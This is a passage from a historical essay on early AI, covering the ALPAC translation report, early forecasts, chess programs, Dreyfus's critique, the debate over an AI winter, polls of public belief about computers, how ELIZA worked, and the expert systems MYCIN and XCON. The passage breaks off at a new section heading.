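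To judge translation quality, the committee relied on an experiment by one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll. He took six English versions of passages from a Russian book, three by human translators and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. Each student saw only one version of a sentence, and nobody told them which versions came from machines. They then compared each sentence with a careful translation of the original and rated how much the careful translation added. A low rating was a sign that the sentence was faithful to the original. Eighteen people who could read scientific Russian did the same, but compared the sentences with the original text.

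The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36. The machine translations scored 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The six translations ranked in almost the same order for faithfulness. In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

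Carroll's experiment is one of the few from this period that measured machines and people on the same task. It clearly shows that the 1954 forecasts were too high, but also that the machines were far from useless. They scored near the middle of the scale, and some of their sentences scored higher than some of the human ones.

The committee printed samples from four systems so that readers could judge them. In translating an article about space biology, two of the systems listed "onion/bow" among the seeds sent into orbit. The Russian word *luk* means both, and the programs printed both because they could not select the right meaning. The committee set eleven smooth sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system beside these samples and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

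Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a demonstration built for a handful of sentences. The objection is fair if the comparison implies that the technology had got worse in ten years. But the committee did describe the early material as simple or selected text, and the contrast shows why a demonstration is a poor guide to ability.

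ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", by which it meant useful text produced without human correction. But according to Hutchins, the report convinced the public and other scientists that the whole enterprise had failed, and for years researchers found an interest in it almost shameful. They underestimated the technology. The Air Force system was already processing about 100,000 Russian words per working day, and in 1970 the Air Force adopted a better one, Systran, which grew out of the Georgetown work.

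### The money for translation

ALPAC estimated that the government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate for American translation research alone. The larger figure includes the committee's own costs, a grant to a British group, linguistics that had little to do with translation and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment.

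According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial government funding in the United States for about twenty years. Some of that funding had already stopped, however. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had also finished before the report. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) named a few projects that were still active but thought enthusiasm for the field had faded.

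The committee wanted some research on language to continue, and its report recommended support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Pierce was asked for a separate statement for fear that the report, read alone, might end that support too. In it, he proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the field.

Disappointment was clearly one reason for this cut, since the sponsors had asked for evidence and the evidence was poor. But the committee also wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation. Thousands of human translators were available at low rates, so the cost of even a considerably better machine would have been hard to justify.

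### What the founders of AI forecast

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Its organisers, who included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, expected ten selected scientists to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, try to judge this proposal without hindsight and find it fairly reasonable. Computers already did calculations that only skilled people could do, so it was natural to expect that they would soon do easier things, such as understanding a sentence. Nobody yet knew that tasks people find easy are often the hardest to program. Even then there was reason for doubt, because the IBM 701 had a fast memory of only 73,728 bits, about nine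 kilobytes. Anyone expecting intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the next year, Herbert Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to warn society's leaders of developments only a decade away.

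Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original and found that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, with their greatest advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level intelligence.

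The context limits what Simon expected to happen to employment, but not his claim about what machines could do. He was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the work where machines' lead over them is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes another 1960 passage in which Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

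Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He gave no test for this claim, so it is harder to check than Simon's chess forecast. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, did give dates. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design successors better than itself would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years to 24.

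Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that Simon and Newell's predictions drew the attention of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the defence agency that became the main sponsor of AI. Sounding important may have helped AI win funding, but J. C. R. Licklider, who set up ARPA's computing office and first funded much of this work, was far more cautious than Simon and probably did not take the forecasts at face value. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little thinking of military value on their own before 1980. He was more interested in computers that helped people think, and he wrote that the period in which people and computers would need each other might last 10 years or 500.

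### The chess programs

Chess forecasts were the only ones that could be checked against game results. Many of the field's founders also cared about chess because they believed that a program able to play it at a great level would have captured the core of human thought.

In the late 1950s Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote one of the first programs to play complete games of chess. It looked four turns ahead, two by each player, and considered seven plausible moves at each turn, so it had 2,401 (7 × 7 × 7 × 7) final positions to compare. A competent amateur could beat it easily. The program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw was no stronger, and in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner.

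The first program to compete in human tournaments was Mac Hack VI, by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, it played 18 tournament games, of which it won three, drew three and lost twelve. Its rating was a little over 1,200 after its first event and between about 1,400 and 1,500 later in the year, the level of a modest club player. The world champion, Tigran Petrosian, was at roughly 2,650. The Elo formula turns the difference *d* between the two ratings into the weaker player's expected score:

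expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With a difference of 1,200 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 1,000), or about one point in a thousand games. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, but no plausible correction would make the forecast correct. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than forecast.

Some experts still expected rapid progress. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, although he was well below world-championship standard.

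Chess was difficult for computers largely because there were so many possible moves to examine. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so searching every possibility one more move ahead for each player multiplies the work by about 900. Programs could reduce the work by ignoring moves that looked poor, but then they sometimes missed the best one.

### Dreyfus's objection and his lost game

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force. He observed that work on translation, games and problem solving had all followed the same course, with quick success on simple cases and then very little progress. He compared researchers who treated the early success as a first step towards solving harder cases to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon.

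The pattern alone proves little, since many technologies stall before they succeed. Dreyfus's more serious claim, developed in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was that everyday understanding cannot be written down as rules. An example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person MIT employed to study machine translation, helps to show why. He imagined a story in which a child is looking for his toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

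A programmer can add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens. But in a spy story a tiny box might well be inside a writing pen, so the program needs a second rule for recognising spy stories. That rule will have exceptions too, because a spy may have children and own a playpen. Each rule needs something to determine when it applies, and if that is always another rule, the list never ends. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this problem because they have bodies and purposes and are already involved in a situation that makes some things matter and others not, rather than starting from a list of isolated facts.

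Dreyfus was attacking digital computers that follow explicit rules about explicit facts, which was how almost everyone in AI then worked. Researchers could reply that the brain is a physical system, so some machine could in principle do whatever it does. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligent machines are impossible, but Dreyfus's argument was narrower than that. The programs that much later chose well between the meanings of words like "pen" learned to do so from large amounts of text, without anyone writing the rules. This supports his diagnosis of the methods of the 1960s but counts against his broader doubts about digital computers, because those programs run on them.

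Researchers could also reply that a machine need not work as people do. Dreyfus had argued that good chess players notice the promising part of the board before they calculate, and that programs which could only calculate would get stuck as the possibilities multiplied. He was right about the programs of 1965 but underestimated how far calculation would go once computers became fast enough.

The best-remembered reply to Dreyfus was a game of chess. He had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and had mentioned a program's defeat by a ten-year-old. In 1967 he played the program Mac Hack at MIT and lost. The newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), reported the result and mocked him with a headline about the ten-year-old.

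The game showed that Dreyfus's description of chess programs was out of date within two years. He had been describing existing programs and had not claimed that machines would never play good chess, though critics treated his loss as a failed prediction. The loss also shows little about the program's strength, since Dreyfus was a weak player himself. Mac Hack's 18 tournament games are much better evidence. In them it played like a fair amateur, still far short of Simon's forecast. The chess results do not bear on whether rules could capture the meaning of a sentence. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticism the most substantive that AI received in its early years and guesses, without being sure, that he himself would have found it persuasive at the time.

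### The robot in *Life* magazine

In November 1970 *Life* published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute had built with ARPA money. Darrach told readers that, with the right equipment, it could travel around the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and deciding for itself to bridge crevices. He also quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would be a genius a few months later.

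The real Shakey was a wheeled cabinet with a television camera. In specially prepared rooms containing large, plain blocks, it could work out a route and push a block to a chosen place, which was new and difficult. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said that Darrach never saw the demonstrations he described, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit.

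Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he said that Darrach had made it up, and that he himself had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so it may not be what he thought in 1970. But the immediate denial, Raphael's account and Darrach's plain mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", are good reasons not to use the quotation as evidence of Minsky's views.

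Even so, the optimism also came from researchers. Three years earlier Minsky had predicted that machines would master most of the intellect within a generation, and Darrach reported that other researchers estimated 15 years. He also mentioned engineers who considered the whole subject hoopla. His main distortion was to present a laboratory robot as nearly finished and the most extreme date as the leading forecast.

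A 1972 survey, the earliest of its kind, is a better guide to expert opinion. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field thought computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Expected arrival | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

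The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The 27%, about 18 people, were wrong, since no such machine existed by 1992. But the largest group expected to wait more than half a century, and readers of *Life* or of the founders' best-known sentences would not have got that impression. The sample was small and Michie did not record how confident anyone was, so small differences between the groups mean little. Polls from the period give some evidence of what the general public, as distinct from this group, believed.

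### Did disappointment cause an AI winter?

Many histories describe the years from about 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter, and they usually begin their accounts in Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for university research there, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess AI, and his report appeared in 1973. Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed the ambitious work in between, such as building general-purpose robots, which was supposed to unite the two in a single science. He thought its results had fallen far short of its promises, partly because the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very rapidly as problems become more realistic. Some histories say the government then ended support for AI at all but two universities.

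According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. The historian Jon Agar, who re-examined the episode in 2020, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning. He also traces its verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. On this reading, AI's failures gave Lighthill his arguments, but they weren't the only reason the council wanted a report. Agar adds that researchers had presented narrow results as steps towards general intelligence, so a critic could attack the whole field by disputing that connection.

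American researchers lost funding for a different reason. During the Vietnam War, Congress grew worried about military influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. The restriction would have hurt AI laboratories even if all their forecasts had come true, because ARPA had been supporting them without formal competition or fixed deliverables.

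The roboticist Hans Moravec's recollections suggest that disappointment also mattered. He remembered researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Having promised ARPA too much, they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He recalled that the agency decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Garvey relies on this account to argue that broken promises brought on the winter. It is one participant's memory, and it doesn't show how much of the cut came from ARPA's irritation and how much from its new legal duty to demand military results, though both could easily have contributed.

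Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence, almost tripled in the supposedly worst years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. In Haigh's view, the cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches from which others learned the history.

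Membership figures measure interest, so they cannot show that research funding held up. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, acknowledges that the new law and Lighthill's report caused difficulties for basic research, but says that overall funding from government and industry survived because sponsors expected useful applications. He calls the decade from 1975 a boom. Nobody in this dispute offers a full series of spending figures for the 1970s, so it remains uncertain whether funding fell overall and, if so, by how much.

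Specific losses are easier to establish. American translation research shrank to a few projects, funding for perceptrons and similar learning machines nearly disappeared, and Edinburgh and some of ARPA's favoured laboratories lost funding. The link between misjudged ability and lost money is best documented in translation, because the sponsors commissioned a test and acted on the results.

Disappointment also changed what researchers were willing to say. Muehlhauser found few experts after about 1973 who discussed the prospect of human-level machines within the next few decades. Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory growing explosively when he first visited in 1974, but he remembered that by the time he returned as a graduate student, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". Many researchers turned to programs that would do one expert's job well. When enthusiasm returned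 in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much.

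## 1963 to 1991: what polls and the ELIZA program showed about public belief

In 1963 Robert Lee asked a national sample of Americans whether they agreed with a list of statements about computers. His survey, published in 1970, is the earliest that historians use to judge what the public made of the "electronic brain" headlines of 1946. Lee found two separate beliefs in the answers. The first was that the computer is a useful tool that speeds up science and frees people for more interesting work. The second was that it is an awesome thinking machine, strange and a little frightening, and perhaps smarter than people. People who held one belief were neither more nor less likely to hold the other.

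*A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of Lee's statements. The first is "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", and the rest call the machines "they" or "these machines". If the interviewers kept to that order, people heard the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain" shortly before they judged whether the machines could think, which may have made them readier to say yes.

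In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) ran another national survey with Time magazine. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that about 92% of adults thought a person could not escape the influence of computers. It also reports that 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, while 40% disagreed. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), probably a notice of the same survey, reports that most Americans still thought computers were improving life. Martin cites the AFIPS survey as part of her evidence that the belief in thinking machines lasted, but she gives no percentages for any of the surveys she cites.

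### What Canadians thought computers could do

Canadian figures are more complete. In June 1971, a government contractor interviewed 1,030 people face to face to find out whether households would accept computer services in the home. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points and the following answers.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
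|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Computers are extremely accurate and exact | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53% | 30% | 16% |

When another question asked people to choose a description of the computer, 60% called it a very efficient mathematical machine, 19% just another appliance and 16% an intelligent machine. Fewer than half of those who chose "intelligent machine", or 7% of the whole sample, thought it more intelligent than the average person.

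In the sample, 77% denied that computers think and 53% saw almost no limit to what computers can do, so at least 30% gave both answers. These answers are compatible, because a person can expect computers to run the railways and diagnose illnesses without believing that they have thoughts.

No test available in 1971 could settle whether a machine thinks as people do, because that depends on what goes on inside it. Tests could measure what a machine can do, and those of the day had found severe limits. In 1967 the best-known chess program had played like a modest club player, and machine translations still needed people to correct them. "Almost no limit" therefore greatly overstated what the computers of 1971 could do. It looks more accurate as a forecast, but the wording leaves open whether people meant it as a forecast or as a description of existing computers.

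The researchers also found seven clusters of answers that tended to go together. One, which they labelled "supermachine", linked the beliefs that computers can think, have almost no limits, make better decisions than people and are extremely accurate. Belief in the benefits of computers formed a separate cluster, much as Lee had found in the United States. Together, the seven clusters accounted for only 53% of the variation in the answers, and the researchers attributed some of the rest to public confusion about computers.

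Only 13% of respondents reported direct contact with a computer, though 72% said that something printed by a computer came into their home, usually a bill. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as contact. In group discussions before the survey, the moderator asked people to imagine a machine that might help them at home in 1980. Women in Toronto imagined one that would polish the floors or do the ironing. Some people in Montreal called the computer "la savante", the learned one, or spoke of it as a kind of supreme being.

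The Toronto men doubted that much of what they imagined would arrive in their lifetimes. They were probably too pessimistic, because the survey's list of services included banking from home, on-screen road maps and chess against a computer, all of which were ordinary within about thirty years.

### Whether familiarity weakened the belief

If people got the idea of a thinking machine from newspapers and films, it should have faded as they encountered real computers at work, at school and, from the late 1970s, at home. The surveys that followed are a poor test of this prediction.

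In the mid-1970s, the magazine Creative Computing ran a survey as a classroom exercise. Its *Interview* (1976) told students to fill in a questionnaire, interview an adult each and send their class's totals to the magazine. Answers came from 543 young people and 300 adults. The pupils had teachers interested in computers and interviewed whichever adults they could find, so the results cannot represent the American public. The magazine still compared its adults with those in the AFIPS survey. It reported a positive shift because 37% agreed that computers dehumanise society, down from 54%. The difference may be due as much to who answered as to any change in opinion.

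None of the magazine's 17 statements was about whether computers think. The closest was that computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe, and 73% of adults and 61% of young people agreed. The two groups differed more on whether computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, which 80% of adults but only 57% of young people believed. The young people were closer to the truth on this, because a computer, unlike a lathe, could by then play chess if given new instructions.

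In 1981 P. R. Morrison used Lee's questionnaire in Australia. According to Agnir, Morrison saw a shift towards negative attitudes over about ten years, with much concern that computers would destroy jobs and dehumanise people. But Lee had done his interviews 18 years earlier in the United States, and Australians might already have been more worried than Americans in 1963.

Martin reports that D. L. Turnipseed and M. O. Burns, in a study published in 1991, still found people who thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. So the belief outlasted the arrival of the personal computer. Martin gives no percentages, so her account doesn't show whether it had become less common.

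Comparisons within the Canadian survey give mixed evidence. The computer was called an intelligent machine by 10% of professionals and managers, compared with 17% of blue-collar workers. Yet executives, business owners, sales staff and clerks held the "supermachine" beliefs a little more strongly than everyone else, although office workers had more contact with computers than manual workers.

Computer errors may have lowered expectations more than contact with computers alone. Of the Canadians, 29% said that computer errors, for example in bills, had caused trouble for them or their family. Among people who did not see the computer mainly as a mathematical machine, those who had not had such trouble were clearly more convinced of its benefits. Raymond Beauregard's study of teachers, which Agnir summarises, similarly found that those who had never seen a computer, or had never had trouble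 with one, held more favourable attitudes.

People who had used computers tended to like them more. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971), a companion volume to the Canadian report, found that 21% of the people who most accepted computers had used one directly, against 4% of those who accepted them least. Some of the humanities teachers whom Agnir interviewed said that buying a computer had changed their attitude. But people can come to like a machine without judging its abilities more accurately, and most questionnaires of the time measured fondness or fear.

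Favourable attitudes toward computers did not reliably lead people to use them. B. Offir interviewed physiology teachers at the University of London, who were highly positive about computers in teaching. Offir then arranged for programs that suited their courses and offered the teachers machines to run them, but none of the teachers used the programs.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

While Lee's results were still unpublished, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote a program that appeared to hold a conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* dates the work to between 1964 and 1966. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer at MIT, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum named it ELIZA after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Its best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist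 who turns a patient's remarks into questions.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains in full how the program works. A script is a list of keywords with rules attached, and the largest he had tried held about 50 keywords. The program reads a sentence from left to right, looking up each word and swapping pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I" and "my" becomes "your". It then takes the most important keyword and tries its decomposition rules, which are patterns that cut a sentence into parts. It tries them in order until one fits, then follows a reassembly rule, which specifies a stock phrase and the part of the sentence to copy into it.

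Suppose a user types "You are very helpful", for which the keyword is "you".

| Step | What the program has |
|---|---|
| Swap the pronoun | I are very helpful |
| Try the pattern: any words + "I remind you of" + any words | No match |
| Try the pattern: any words + "I are" + any words | Match, with "very helpful" as the last part |
| Apply the reassembly rule: "What makes you think I am" + last part | What makes you think I am very helpful |

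The user never sees the ungrammatical "I are very helpful." When another sentence fits the same pattern, ELIZA uses the next reassembly rule on its list, so the replies vary.

ELIZA's script ranked keywords by importance. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I" would be a dull echo, "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he had noticed that people who say it often have one person in mind, so the program could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of?" ELIZA's apparent tact in such cases came from the insight he had written into the script.

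When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints something like "Please go on" or a sentence it prepared earlier from a remark containing "my". In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and printed the sentence it had saved, though the reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

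Weizenbaum did not think this amounted to understanding. He wrote that the right test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, not whether it could keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded almost everything people told it. Still, in 1966 he was hopeful about its successors. He wanted a version that would build a picture of the person, notice that someone who claimed to be unmarried had later mentioned a wife, and perhaps argue about it.

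### What ELIZA's users believed

ELIZA's role as a therapist hid much of its lack of knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what a boat is and has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumptions about ELIZA, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they were supplying the knowledge and insight they credited to the program.

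Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. He did not say how many people, or how he had tried to convince them.

Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by predicting that once people understand how a program works, they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. This is an early description of what researchers now call the AI effect. His later stories suggest that understanding a program did not always have this effect. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and must have known it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Retellings often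 merge the two incidents and describe the secretary as outraged to learn that he could read what she typed.

Some psychiatrists saw a use for such programs. In 1966 Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who had written a similar program, proposed that computers could provide therapy in hospitals that were short of therapists. They thought one system might handle several hundred patients an hour if the method proved beneficial.

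In 1966 Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, because people might then trust its judgement too. Colby's proposal for computer therapy alarmed him further, and by 1976 he was arguing more broadly that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. He included therapy among these because it depends on one person's respect and understanding for another. A hospital could test Colby's proposal by measuring whether patients improved, but a good result would not answer Weizenbaum's moral objection. His 1966 warning, by contrast, was about people misjudging what a program can do, and could be right or wrong about any particular system.

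The ELIZA effect takes its name from these reports, but they are weak evidence. Some people responded strongly to a simple program, but the reports do not establish how common this was, and there was no comparison group. It is also unclear what the users believed. The secretary may have felt that the program understood her, or she may have wanted privacy from the man beside her, as she would when writing a diary.

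Weizenbaum had asked for more rigorous experiments, and Colby ran something close to one in the early 1970s. He wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and sent psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with the program and with real patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. But paranoid patients are often evasive, so PARRY's strange replies, like those of ELIZA's therapist, could seem in character. The psychiatrists also could not ask questions of their own.

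### Experiments on social responses to computers

From the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people treat computers with the manners they use with other people. In one experiment a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance on the same machine, on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave it more favorable ratings, much as they might soften their opinion of a teacher who asked for it in person. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

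This experiment had the comparison groups that Weizenbaum's stories lacked, and it distinguished how people behaved from what they believed. Nass and Youngme Moon concluded in 2000 that people apply social habits to computers without thinking, even though they know the machine has no feelings. If so, someone could confide in ELIZA without believing anything false about it. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found that people no longer applied these habits to a desktop computer. She suggested that they may do so only with technology that is still new.

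People can trust a computer too much even when they are sure it does not think. In a 1971 survey, most Canadians denied that computers think, yet 35% expected computers to make some important decisions better than people, more than twice the share who thought computers could think. In the Montreal discussions, people trusted a computer's information because the machine seemed too impersonal to be biased, and they lost sight of the programmer who had decided what information it would give. People did not trust computers with everything, however. In a study by Kenneth Kerber that Agnir describes, they favoured computers for calculation but were moderately opposed to letting them make decisions about people.

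## 1980 to 2011: the expert-system boom, its collapse, and successes not called AI

Enthusiasm for artificial intelligence returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to individual cases. Their best-known advocate was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a former student of Herbert Simon. Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Feigenbaum insisted a few hundred carefully chosen rules could equal the judgement of a skilled professional. Tests of a few programs supported his claim on narrow tasks, but investors and governments funded work that went far beyond what the tests had shown.

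### How an expert system reasons

An expert system has a store of rules, a set of facts about the current case and an inference engine, which chooses the next rule to use. Knowledge engineers wrote the rules by interviewing experts, testing the program on cases and going back to the expert whenever it made a mistake. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules. Each rule's conclusion has a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports it, with +1 meaning certain.

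The first rule below is an invented example. The other two are simplified from rules that Shortliffe prints.

- If the organism is rod-shaped, is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- If the organism is *Bacteroides*, then choose from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
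- If the patient has meningitis, then rule out clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs (1).

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. For a patient with meningitis, the chain would run like this:

1. The program needs a drug. The second rule can supply one, but only if the organism is *Bacteroides*.
2. The first rule can identify *Bacteroides*, but it needs the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen.
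3. No rule can work these out, so the program asks the doctor, who is certain of the stain and shape and puts 0.8 on growth without oxygen.
4. The program takes the weakest of the three answers, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.6, which gives 0.48 for *Bacteroides*.
5. The second rule lists five drugs, the third strikes out clindamycin and erythromycin, and chloramphenicol is left at the top.

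When several rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainties. If another rule also pointed to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.5, the program would close half of the remaining gap to full certainty, going from 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74. Designers had learned that people distrusted a system that gave only answers, so a doctor could ask MYCIN to justify its advice and see the rules behind it.

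### What the best systems achieved

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before the laboratory has identified the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

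| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases a majority approved (of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, so the test shows that the program prescribed about as well as specialists on this task, but not that it was better. Neither MYCIN nor any specialist scored above 65%, largely because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, four judges would have given penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked penicillin alone unacceptable.

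MYCIN also had help from doctors, who had already examined the patients and written down the facts. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be liable for its mistakes. It never went into routine hospital use.

The most famous commercial system was R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used under the name XCON. DEC built VAX computers to order from a long list of parts, and customers' orders often left out a necessary part or combined parts that did not work together. Attempts to check the orders with ordinary software had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that started from the order and applied rules until it had a complete, workable design. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%,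 and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Haigh's figure of more than $40 million a year may be higher because it covers both XCON and a related system.

These savings are DEC's own estimates, and the company had a reason to be generous, since it sold computers for AI work and XCON made it look like a leader in the field. DEC gave stronger evidence of the program's value by making it part of its manufacturing and continuing to pay for its maintenance. Maintenance was expensive. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, reports that the program had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980 and later 2,500. The first maintenance team needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

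By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the claimed savings. But few other companies had a problem as large as DEC's to spread such costs over.

Some of the gains may never have become public. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a speaker from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights was bringing in over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, but others took him seriously, and United did not let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

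### Why the systems were brittle

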